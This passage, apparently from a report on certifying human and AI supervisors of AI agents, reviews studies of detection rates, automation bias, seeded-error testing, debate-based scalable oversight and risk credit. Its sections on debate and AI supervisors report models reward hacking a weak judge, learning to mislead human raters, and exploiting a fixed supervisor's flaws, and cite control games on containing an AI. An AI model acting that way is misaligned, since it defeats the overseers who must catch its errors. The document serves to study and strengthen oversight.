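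Each participant received two correct solutions, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants overrode them. A certifier therefore cannot tell whether the advanced programmers were better at recognising defects or just more suspicious of all the code.

### Members of the public and simulated users

Many people who use AI systems have no relevant training and nobody else to check the output. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford (2025) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten. The participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they liked.

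Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. These models are now old, and newer ones may communicate better with patients. But the gap of 60 percentage points in identifying conditions shows that testing a model alone can badly mislead a certifier. According to Peh and colleagues, ChatBench, another study of people working with AI, shows that an AI's accuracy alone doesn't predict the accuracy of a person who works with it.

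Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, and the results did not predict how the real participants failed. A provider can test thousands of simulated users overnight, which can help it find confusing screens before a real test. But it can't use them to measure human supervisors' detection rate. Simulated users are especially unsuited to estimating the rate for the weakest supervisors, because copies of one model probably differ from one another less than people do.

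### Choosing whom to test

A certifier should start from the least able supervisor whom the deployer may lawfully employ, because a provider who asks for volunteers will probably get capable and interested ones. In a licensed profession, the least able supervisor could be someone who qualified last week. For many other jobs, the law gives little guidance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant with the EU's AI Act. In those jobs, the supervisor specification has to set the minimum, and the certificate should explicitly exclude anyone below it.

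The billing specification requires two years' experience and a one-day course. A fair test would include plenty of engineers who barely meet both requirements. Suppose these engineers stop 70% of wrong-access changes and more experienced ones stop 92%. If 3 of 15 participants are in the first group, the expected average is about 88%, but a company that hires only engineers like those 3 would have only 70% of these changes stopped. The certifier should therefore report each group separately and either certify the lower figure or raise the minimum requirements.

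The participants should also come from several employers, since colleagues share habits and training. The certifier should choose participants with the skills that the oversight task requires. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that overseeing a vehicle may require sustained vigilance, while overseeing a hiring tool may require training in ethical reasoning.

Experience only roughly indicates which supervisors are least able. Senior residents in Singapore working without AI found no more cancers than juniors did, and frequent users of AI agents were no better than others at fixing silent defects. A supervisor may also be weak on one kind of error and strong on another. Performance on one task generally predicts performance on another only weakly, according to Peh and colleagues. A certifier could run a small pilot with several groups and several kinds of error, then recruit most heavily from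 the group that does worst on the errors that matter most.

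## Testing whether supervisors stay attentive

A supervisor who catches an error in a test may miss the same error on an ordinary working day. Three separate effects can cause this, and each needs its own comparison:

| Effect | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | People notice less the longer they have been watching | Compare similar errors early and late in a shift |
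| Automation bias | People accept a machine's output without enough checking | Compare the same cases with and without the machine's output |
| Prevalence effect | People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare | Compare the same errors at high and low error rates |

A short test tends to hide all of them. It ends before people tire, and its designers usually include many AI errors to get enough data from each participant. The errors are then no longer rare, and participants soon learn to distrust the AI.

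### Rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the prevalence effect in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners showed it in studies cited by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

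*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, targets appeared in about half of the images in one condition and in at most 30% in the other, most often 2–5%. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (a higher *c*), but there was no reliable effect on how well they could distinguish targets from other items (*d*′). The size of the shift in reluctance is less certain, because shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

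Suppose half of the actions in a test are harmful, and a supervisor has a *d*′ of 2.8 and a *c* of 0. They stop 92% of the harmful actions and wrongly stop 8% of the correct ones. In service, only 50 of the agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. If the supervisor's *c* rises to 1 and *d*′ stays the same, they stop only 66% of the harmful actions. About 17 get through rather than the 4 expected from the test, so the claim that at most 10 get through is false. The false-override rate also falls, from 8% to 0.8%.

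A certifier can't correct for this with the figures from Wolfe's experiment and has to measure detection at the error rate supervisors will face in service. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Supervisors of AI systems seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them.

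### Long shifts

In classic vigilance experiments, people watch or listen for brief signals and can't go back to one they missed. In screening, the image stays visible until the viewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Approving database changes is like screening, whereas watching an agent act in real time is closer to the vigilance experiments. A decline measured in one of these jobs may not occur in the other.

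Attention can fade in approval work too, as it seemed to among the testers in Anthropic's study. They may have been tired, but they may also have learned that most prompts were harmless, which would be a prevalence effect. A certifier could test this by giving some supervisors a long break late in a session. Their detection rate should recover if they were mainly tired, but probably wouldn't if they had learned to expect harmless commands.

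### Following the AI

In a crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn knee ligaments in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But in 132 of the 290 errors they made with the AI (45.5%), the AI's diagnosis was wrong and the clinician read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

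The 45.5% is a share of the clinicians' remaining errors, not the share of the AI's errors that they missed. A certifier can work out the second figure from the published breakdown. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings. Clinicians got 77% of those right when reading alone but only 67% right when shown the AI's wrong diagnosis, so they missed 33% of its errors. They wrongly overrode fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. Overall, the AI corrected about six diagnoses for every one it changed from right to wrong.

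Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely completely on the system. None of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them. A deployer therefore can't detect automation bias by asking supervisors whether they have it.

The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

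A deployed AI may produce hundreds of correct outputs between errors, so its supervisors have more reason to trust it than those radiologists had. A realistic test should therefore include long runs of correct outputs.

### A test that resembles an ordinary shift

A certifier can avoid most of these distortions by running seeded tests during normal work:

1. The certifier collects errors that the AI system has made, or close variants of them, and experts confirm that they are errors.
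2. Supervisors work full shifts with their usual workload, screen, targets and interruptions.
3. The certifier inserts the errors at random times, including the last hour. Supervisors know that seeded errors exist but not when one will appear.
4. If a supervisor approves a seeded action, the software records the miss and blocks the action, so that nobody comes to harm.
5. The certifier records each decision, how long it took and how far into the shift it came.
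6. Supervisors get their results only after the test, because immediate feedback could change how they respond to later errors.
7. Experts recheck a random sample of ordinary actions. If supervisors caught 85% of the seeded errors but only 60% of the real ones, the seeded errors were too easy.

Keeping errors rare makes the test slow. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a certifier needs roughly 246 seeded errors, even if all the results are independent. The billing agent from the earlier example proposes 1,000 changes a month, of which 15 are harmful. One company would face this choice:

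| Seeded errors per month | Share of changes that are harmful | Months needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – |
| 5 | 2.0% | 49 |
| 15 | 3.0% | 16 |
| 100 | 10.5% | 2.5 |

If 20 similar companies each add 5 seeded errors a month, the certifier can finish in two and a half months with the harmful share still at 2%. Pooling companies also brings in more supervisors, which improves the estimate more than adding errors per supervisor. Measuring vigilance decline takes longer, because the certifier needs about 290 seeded errors early in shifts and another 290 late in them for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 70%.

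### Threat image projection

Many countries require a version of this method at airports. Becker and colleagues describe how *threat image projection* works:

1. Software adds a picture of a gun, explosive or other threat to the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag.
2. The screener examines the bag as usual.
3. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately tells them that it was a projected image.
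4. The results count towards a monthly score for each screener.
5. A screener whose score falls below the standard has to take remedial training.

Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker and colleagues tested whether such images could also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Half of the students also saw 50 extra "probe" displays scattered through the task, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The other half saw 50 extra displays in a single block, with a T in half of them. Both groups found more of the real Ts with the extra displays than without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

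This improvement is good for safety but makes measurement harder, because the probes changed the performance a certifier would want to measure. They raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A further experiment suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, not because they got feedback. If a deployer seeds errors during certification and then stops, supervisors may therefore become less likely to catch real ones. The certificate should require the deployer to keep seeding errors at about the same rate.

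The benefit was also narrow. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the probes. Eye tracking indicated that the probes drew their attention to items resembling that letter, without making them inspect more items. Screeners who often see projected guns might likewise get better at finding guns but not unfamiliar explosives. The billing supervisors might get better at noticing deleted records but still miss wrong charges.

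Screeners may also learn to recognise projected images that look slightly artificial or come from a small, reused set. A high score would then be weak evidence that they can spot real threats. An AI deployer has an advantage because a seeded database change can look exactly like a real one, but supervisors could still notice if all the seeded changes come from the same account or arrive on the hour.

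Drug manufacturers have a related problem with the people who check filled vials for particles and cracks. Under Annex 1 of the EU's guidelines on manufacturing medicines, these inspectors should requalify at least once a year, using samples from the manufacturer's defect library and allowing for difficult conditions such as fatigue. This shows whether a tired inspector can still recognise a known defect, but it shows less about attention on the production line if inspectors know they are being tested or the test contains more defects than normal production. A certifier could combine the two methods by giving supervisors a qualification test before they start and seeding errors once they are working.

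### How people oversee software agents

Supervising an agent involves more than approving its actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use software agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code that passed its tests as correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the developers' approach as efficient, not perfect. Twelve of the 17 work for the same company as the researchers, so the interviews can't establish how common these habits are.

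A seeded test should target those habits. For developers who rely on automated tests, the certifier should include errors that those tests miss, such as the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. For developers who control the agent mainly by agreeing on a plan with it, the certifier should include runs in which the agent departs from the plan.

Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt, but experienced users often let the agent run and interrupt only when something looks wrong, so their approval rate may leave out much of what their agents do. A high approval rate is also compatible with careful review. If 1.5% of proposals are harmful, a perfect supervisor approves the other 98.5%. To distinguish that supervisor from one who approves everything, evaluators need to plant errors or have an expert check the decisions later.

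A supervisor who waits for something to look wrong may also step in too late. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the mistake and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In one run from another study, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited for 81 turns. A supervisor who checked halfway through would have seen an agent waiting for a reply.

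In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. Supervisors could use that evidence if the display highlighted it. The certifier should therefore insert some errors early in long runs and measure how many steps pass before the supervisor notices them.

### Review load

*Review load* is the amount of an AI's work that people have to check. A certifier can express it as the share of cases reviewed, cases per supervisor per day, or minutes per case. It matters for attention because a deployer with too few supervisors must give each one more to review. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention. At that rate, an agent that takes 10,000 actions needs intervention at least 1,000 times.

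Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, developed a way to measure the review load that a system needs to reach a given reliability. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest would go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

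reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
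|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of answers sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better predicted whether it was right. If a hospital had 500 such questions a day and each reviewer could check at most 25, it would need six reviewers for Sonnet 5 and eight for GPT-5.4.

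Chatrath and colleagues assumed that their hypothetical reviewers would resolve 90% of cases correctly, whatever the workload. If the hospital hired only six reviewers for GPT-5.4, each would have about 33 cases a day. If their success rate then fell to 75%, the system would no longer qualify, whereas Sonnet 5 would still qualify with equally unreliable reviewers. The last row of the table shows how much inattention each arrangement can tolerate, and a certifier can compare that limit with the results of seeded tests.

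Better selection may also keep reviewers more alert, because finding errors more often gives them more reason to keep looking. If accuracy was the same in both halves of the data, about half of the Sonnet 5 answers sent for review were wrong, compared with about a third for GPT-5.4.

A single figure for review load can still be misleading. Some systems state only a few levels of confidence, so the threshold can't be set precisely. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five levels and qualified only by sending every answer to a reviewer. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of its answers for review but failed to qualify, and would have failed even with perfect reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems across a range of reliability targets.

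### Which remedies work

Many proposed remedies have little evidence behind them. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that reviews of the subject generally recommend remedies without assessing how well they work. Research on rare targets offers more measurements, and many are discouraging:

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they respond | Did not eliminate the prevalence effect |
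| Showing people which parts of an image they have not looked at | No more thorough search and no smaller prevalence effect |
| Having two people search | Mixed results |
| Recording people on video | Better detection overall, but the same prevalence effect |
| Adding a burst of frequent targets with feedback | More rare targets found |

Becker and colleagues summarise these results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the burst of frequent targets also increased false alarms in an earlier experiment. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, which uses a second reader.

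*Fewer prompts* should help in principle, because removing harmless prompts gives supervisors less to review and makes harmful actions a larger share of what remains. If a filter automatically approved 800 of the billing agent's 1,000 monthly changes, all of them harmless, the share of harmful changes among those the supervisors review would rise from 1.5% to 7.5%. But if the filter also approved 3 of the 15 harmful changes, the supervisors would have to catch all of the other 12 to keep the claim true. A certifier therefore has to test the filter and the supervisors together.

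The results above suggest that a *forced check* that only delays the "approve" button won't achieve much. A more promising check makes the supervisor produce evidence, for example by typing how many records a change will delete before the screen shows the answer. Another option is to hide the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee study estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%, but their simulation assumed that clinicians would give the same answers as when they worked alone. Warnings are easier to add, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that they make people less likely to pick up an AI's bias, although the knee study shows that warned clinicians can still make mistakes.

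*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotation, among other measures, against "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It bases this recommendation on general research on automation and attention, not on a trial of rotation among people who supervise agents. A deployer that already seeds errors could run such a trial with little extra work. It could randomly assign some shifts to change tasks every hour and others to continue as before, then compare detection and false-override rates in the last hour of the shift. If rotation made no difference, the deployer could test shorter shifts or a lower daily limit in the same way.

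## Testing supervisors who cannot check the work unaided

Better screens, training and working conditions help only if the supervisor can recognise the errors. Suppose the billing agent from the earlier example rewrites 4,000 lines of pricing code instead of proposing single database changes. An engineer could read every line and still not know whether the new code charges everyone correctly.

*Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably oversee a stronger AI system. The best-known method is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. For example, one model might defend 4,000 lines of new pricing code while another points out that the code charges a customer twice if they cancel on 29 February. The engineer judging the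 debate can't check every line but can run that one case. Advocates of debate expect it to favour the truth because lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie.

### Setting up the comparison

To test this, the certifier needs questions that the judge can't answer alone but whose answers the certifier knows, perhaps from experts or from a program that checks the result. The certifier withholds the answers and compares judges under several conditions:

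| Condition | What the judge gets | What the certifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | The question and the possible answers | How much the judge already knows |
| One adviser | An AI that argues for one answer | How readily the judge follows a persuasive AI |
| Two independent advisers | Two arguments, with no replies | Whether hearing both sides is enough |
| Debate | Two AIs that respond to each other | What the exchange adds |

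In many experiments with a single adviser, the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. If a deployed AI is right 95% of the time, a supervisor who approves everything scores 95%. The certifier should also calculate what the judge would score by always accepting the AI's answer.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, made most of these comparisons with AI judges. They used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right, and two much weaker models acted as judges. They also tested a cooperative discussion in which the advisers look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds.

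| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

On average, debate did no better than the 50% a judge would score by picking between the two advisers' answers at random. A judge who always followed the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, more than with any of these methods. Without those two benchmarks, the rise from 19.6% to 62.1% could look like good supervision.

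The best method also depended on the judge. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3 percentage points better after a cooperative discussion than after a debate, while stronger judges did about 3 or 4 points better after a debate. A certifier should therefore test judges across the whole range of ability that the supervisor specification allows.

### Human and AI judges

Human judges gained from debate in an October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people online for five experiments. Each person chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the debate conditions, participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus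 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again.

In the table, *p* is the probability of a change at least this large if the method had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05.

| Condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
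| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Group vote after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly at first and 53 did at the end. The improvement is significant, but the 95% interval for the final accuracy is roughly 47–68%, so these judges may have ended up no better than chance. Random variation could also explain the difference in final accuracy between debate (57.6%) and a single adviser (48.8%) in groups of this size.

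People who read a debate were more likely to be right when they were confident. Overall, 61% of them chose correctly, but 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct. Only 28% of answers were that confident. If the same pattern held among its own supervisors, a deployer could act on their confident decisions and send the others to an expert. The pattern did not hold among the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who were usually confident in code they had failed to fix.

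The AI judges gave mixed results on the same material:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are significant. Most of these models were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate. They had probably learned many of the facts in training, so a debate could add little. When the researchers instructed the larger models to start from a true or false belief, debate significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o but not the other three. A certifier who tests an AI judge should use questions whose answers can't have been in its training data, such as questions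 about a company's private code.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reported a more practical test. Acting as judges, weaker models labelled stronger models' answers to 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles as right or wrong. In one condition, the judge heard only from the model that had produced the answer. In the other, it also heard from a critic, which was free to agree.

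The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Where the critic helped, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rejection rate for right answers stayed about the same.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings. In one of them, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. So adding a critic can make a judge less careful. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a certifier can measure both conditions before anyone relies on a critic.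 For the pricing code, that means finding out whether engineers run the 29 February case or just take the critic's word. One round of criticism worked as well as a longer exchange, so the test needn't take long.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Judges in debate experiments often don't know which answer the AI would choose. Supervisors usually do, and this exposes them to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always.

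In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and then discussed them with the AI. The discussion raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone scored 75%, answering three of the four questions correctly.

That comparison does not show how well people supervised. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's answer was wrong, a detection rate of about 38%. In 20 of those cases, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. They also rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This made no overall difference, but those participants did better when the AI was wrong.

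In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching 48 questions online. The AI was again right 75% of the time. Participants scored 74% on average, or 73% when the AI also suggested what to look up, so they would have done about as well by accepting every AI answer. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. The hours a supervisor spends checking are therefore poor evidence for a safety claim unless the certifier has also measured how often the supervisor detects wrong answers.

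### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the supervised system gets stronger. They modelled it as a game between a guard and an opponent that tries to defeat the guard, and rated both with the Elo system from chess. The guard's probability of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ₒ − *E*ᵍ)/400))

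where *E*ᵍ is the guard's rating at that game and *E*ₒ is the opponent's. A guard rated 200 points above the opponent wins 76% of the time. If the opponent then gains 300 points and the guard gains none, the guard wins only 36%.

Guards can improve too, so the outcome depends on whether their ratings or their opponents' ratings rise faster as models' general capability increases. In the debate game, better models made better judges but hardly better deceivers, which is encouraging. In a game about finding hidden flaws in code, the opponents improved faster than the inspectors.

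Engels and colleagues then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so five steps with a 90% chance each succeed together only 59% of the time. For a final system 400 points above the first guard in general ability, they estimated these chances of success:

| Game | Probability of success |
|---|---|
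| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. The percentages come from simple games played by models that are now old, so they don't belong in a safety case. But a certifier can use the same method by testing the same supervisors on several AI systems of increasing ability. The certificate should name the strongest system tested, because even a smooth trend may not hold for the next system.

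### When experts disagree about the parts

Debate is supposed to reduce a hard question to a smaller one that the judge can answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, object that some of the smaller questions still require judgement and that experts disagree about them. They are concerned with AI agents that research whether the next AI system is safe. A judge might have to decide, for example, how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Because no answer key exists for such questions, a certifier can't measure a detection rate on them, but can measure how often independent experts agree and limit the certificate to questions on which they usually do.

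The supervisor also has to combine the answers into a conclusion. Suppose ten research papers each support the claim that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance rises to 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine evidence with correlated errors, and that AI agents that share weights and training data make the correlations worse. They accept that breaking up a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

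### How advocates of debate can reply

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate, so advocates can argue that the results underestimate the method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves.

Advocates also see debate as a remedy for a problem with ordinary training, where a model trained on a judge's approval may learn to be convincing instead of correct. In 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human approval made models better at convincing people who had a few minutes to evaluate each answer, but no better at the tasks.

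That result now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the software had cut the texts in the reading task so short that 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they corrected the problems in one setting, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they agree that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

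*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives better evidence of both the problem and the remedy. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. With a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

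The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the critic learned to persuade the judge with weak arguments, and debate worked only after the researchers limited its criticisms to 150 words. Such a limit could also exclude a sound objection that takes longer to explain.

Advocates can also deny that people need to judge each output. In a blog post about the experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton have people set the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the method. Their design uses the critic only during training, and users see only the first model's answer. For a certifier, this kind of debate reduces the number of harmful actions that the system attempts (*H*) but does not raise the detection rate once the system is in use. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that debate gives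 an accurate signal only if both models try to win, so a safety case that relies on debate needs separate evidence that they do.

### When the supervisor is a model

Certifying an AI supervisor is simpler in one respect, because a deployer can use exactly the model that the certifier tested. The certifier can therefore measure the detection rate precisely by testing that model on thousands of errors.

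The result applies only to that version, with that prompt and that access. Different models responded differently to the same debates, as GPT-5.2 and Gemma did. Prompts matter too. When Elasky and colleagues simplified the judge's prompt in one pairing, the critic's advantage fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. For the pricing code, the certificate might record:

| Item | What the certificate fixes |
|---|---|
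| Model | The exact version and its settings |
| Prompt | The full text, including the definition of a harmful change |
| Access | The code, the original request and a copy of the database on which to run test cases |
| Authority | Can block a change; refers uncertain cases to an engineer |
| Supervised system | Version 3 of the billing agent |

A change to any of these calls for a new test. The last item is included because the supervised system can adapt to its supervisor. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that a system trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find and exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the process prevents this. If the provider trains version 4 of the agent on the supervisor's approvals, the detection rate measured with version 3 may be far too high for version 4. The certificate should therefore state whether the agent has learned from this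 supervisor's decisions.

### Shared blind spots

Deployers may hope to make up for one model's weaknesses by adding a second. This works only as far as the two models miss different errors. If each misses a share *m* of the errors, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20% of the 50 harmful actions in the earlier example:

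| Correlation | Share that both miss | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

Similar models probably tend to miss the same things because they learned from similar data in similar ways. Carro and colleagues found no significant benefit from increasing a panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven. Discussion among seven copies left accuracy roughly unchanged (50.9% before, 48.1% after), while discussion among seven judges drawn from several models raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the mixed panel varied personas, so the gain may not be due entirely to the different models.

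Agreement between models can also mislead whoever makes the final decision. In the cooperative discussions that Jiang and colleagues studied, the two advisers agreed on an answer in 607 cases, and the judge accepted it in 605 of them. Many of those answers were wrong. In these cases, a deployer who relied on the judge as an extra safeguard would have gained almost no protection beyond the advisers' own agreement.

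A certifier can measure how often two supervisors miss the same errors by giving both of them work seeded with identical errors. These should include real mistakes by the supervised agent, since a supervisor built on the same model may accept them too. Suppose each supervisor misses 20 of 100 errors, and 15 of those are the same. The second supervisor then catches only 5 of the 20 errors the first missed. If their misses were independent, it would catch about 16. The deployer might do better to replace one supervisor with a model from another developer, or with an engineer, and repeat the test.

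## Deciding how much risk reduction to credit to the supervisor

A safety case that relies on a supervisor has to state how much of the risk the supervisor removes. Process engineers, who have put numbers on people for decades, express this as a *risk reduction factor*. If a supervisor stops a share *d* of harmful actions, the factor is

1 / (1 − *d*)

A supervisor who stops 90% therefore reduces risk by a factor of 10, one who stops 99% by a factor of 100, and one who stops 40% by a factor of only 1.7. The supervisor's *credit* is the factor that a certifier allows in the calculation. Too much credit leaves the other safeguards too weak, and too little makes the provider pay for protection it doesn't need.

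### Process plants: usually a factor of ten

Chemical plants often use *layer of protection analysis*. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event would begin, divides that frequency by the risk reduction factor of each independent safeguard, and compares the result with a target. A safeguard can be an operator who responds to an alarm, for example by closing a valve before a tank overflows.

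According to HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to act correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure may fall to one in a hundred, but no lower. For alarms on which safety depends, HSE expects the following:

- The alarm is obvious, differs from other alarms, has the highest priority and stays on view while it is active.
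- It comes early enough for the operator to assess the situation and act.
- The operator has a written response that is simple and always the same, and has trained in it.
- The alarm system is independent of the system that controls the process, unless that system also meets safety standards.
- The plant states the operator workload and performance it is claiming, and verifies them.

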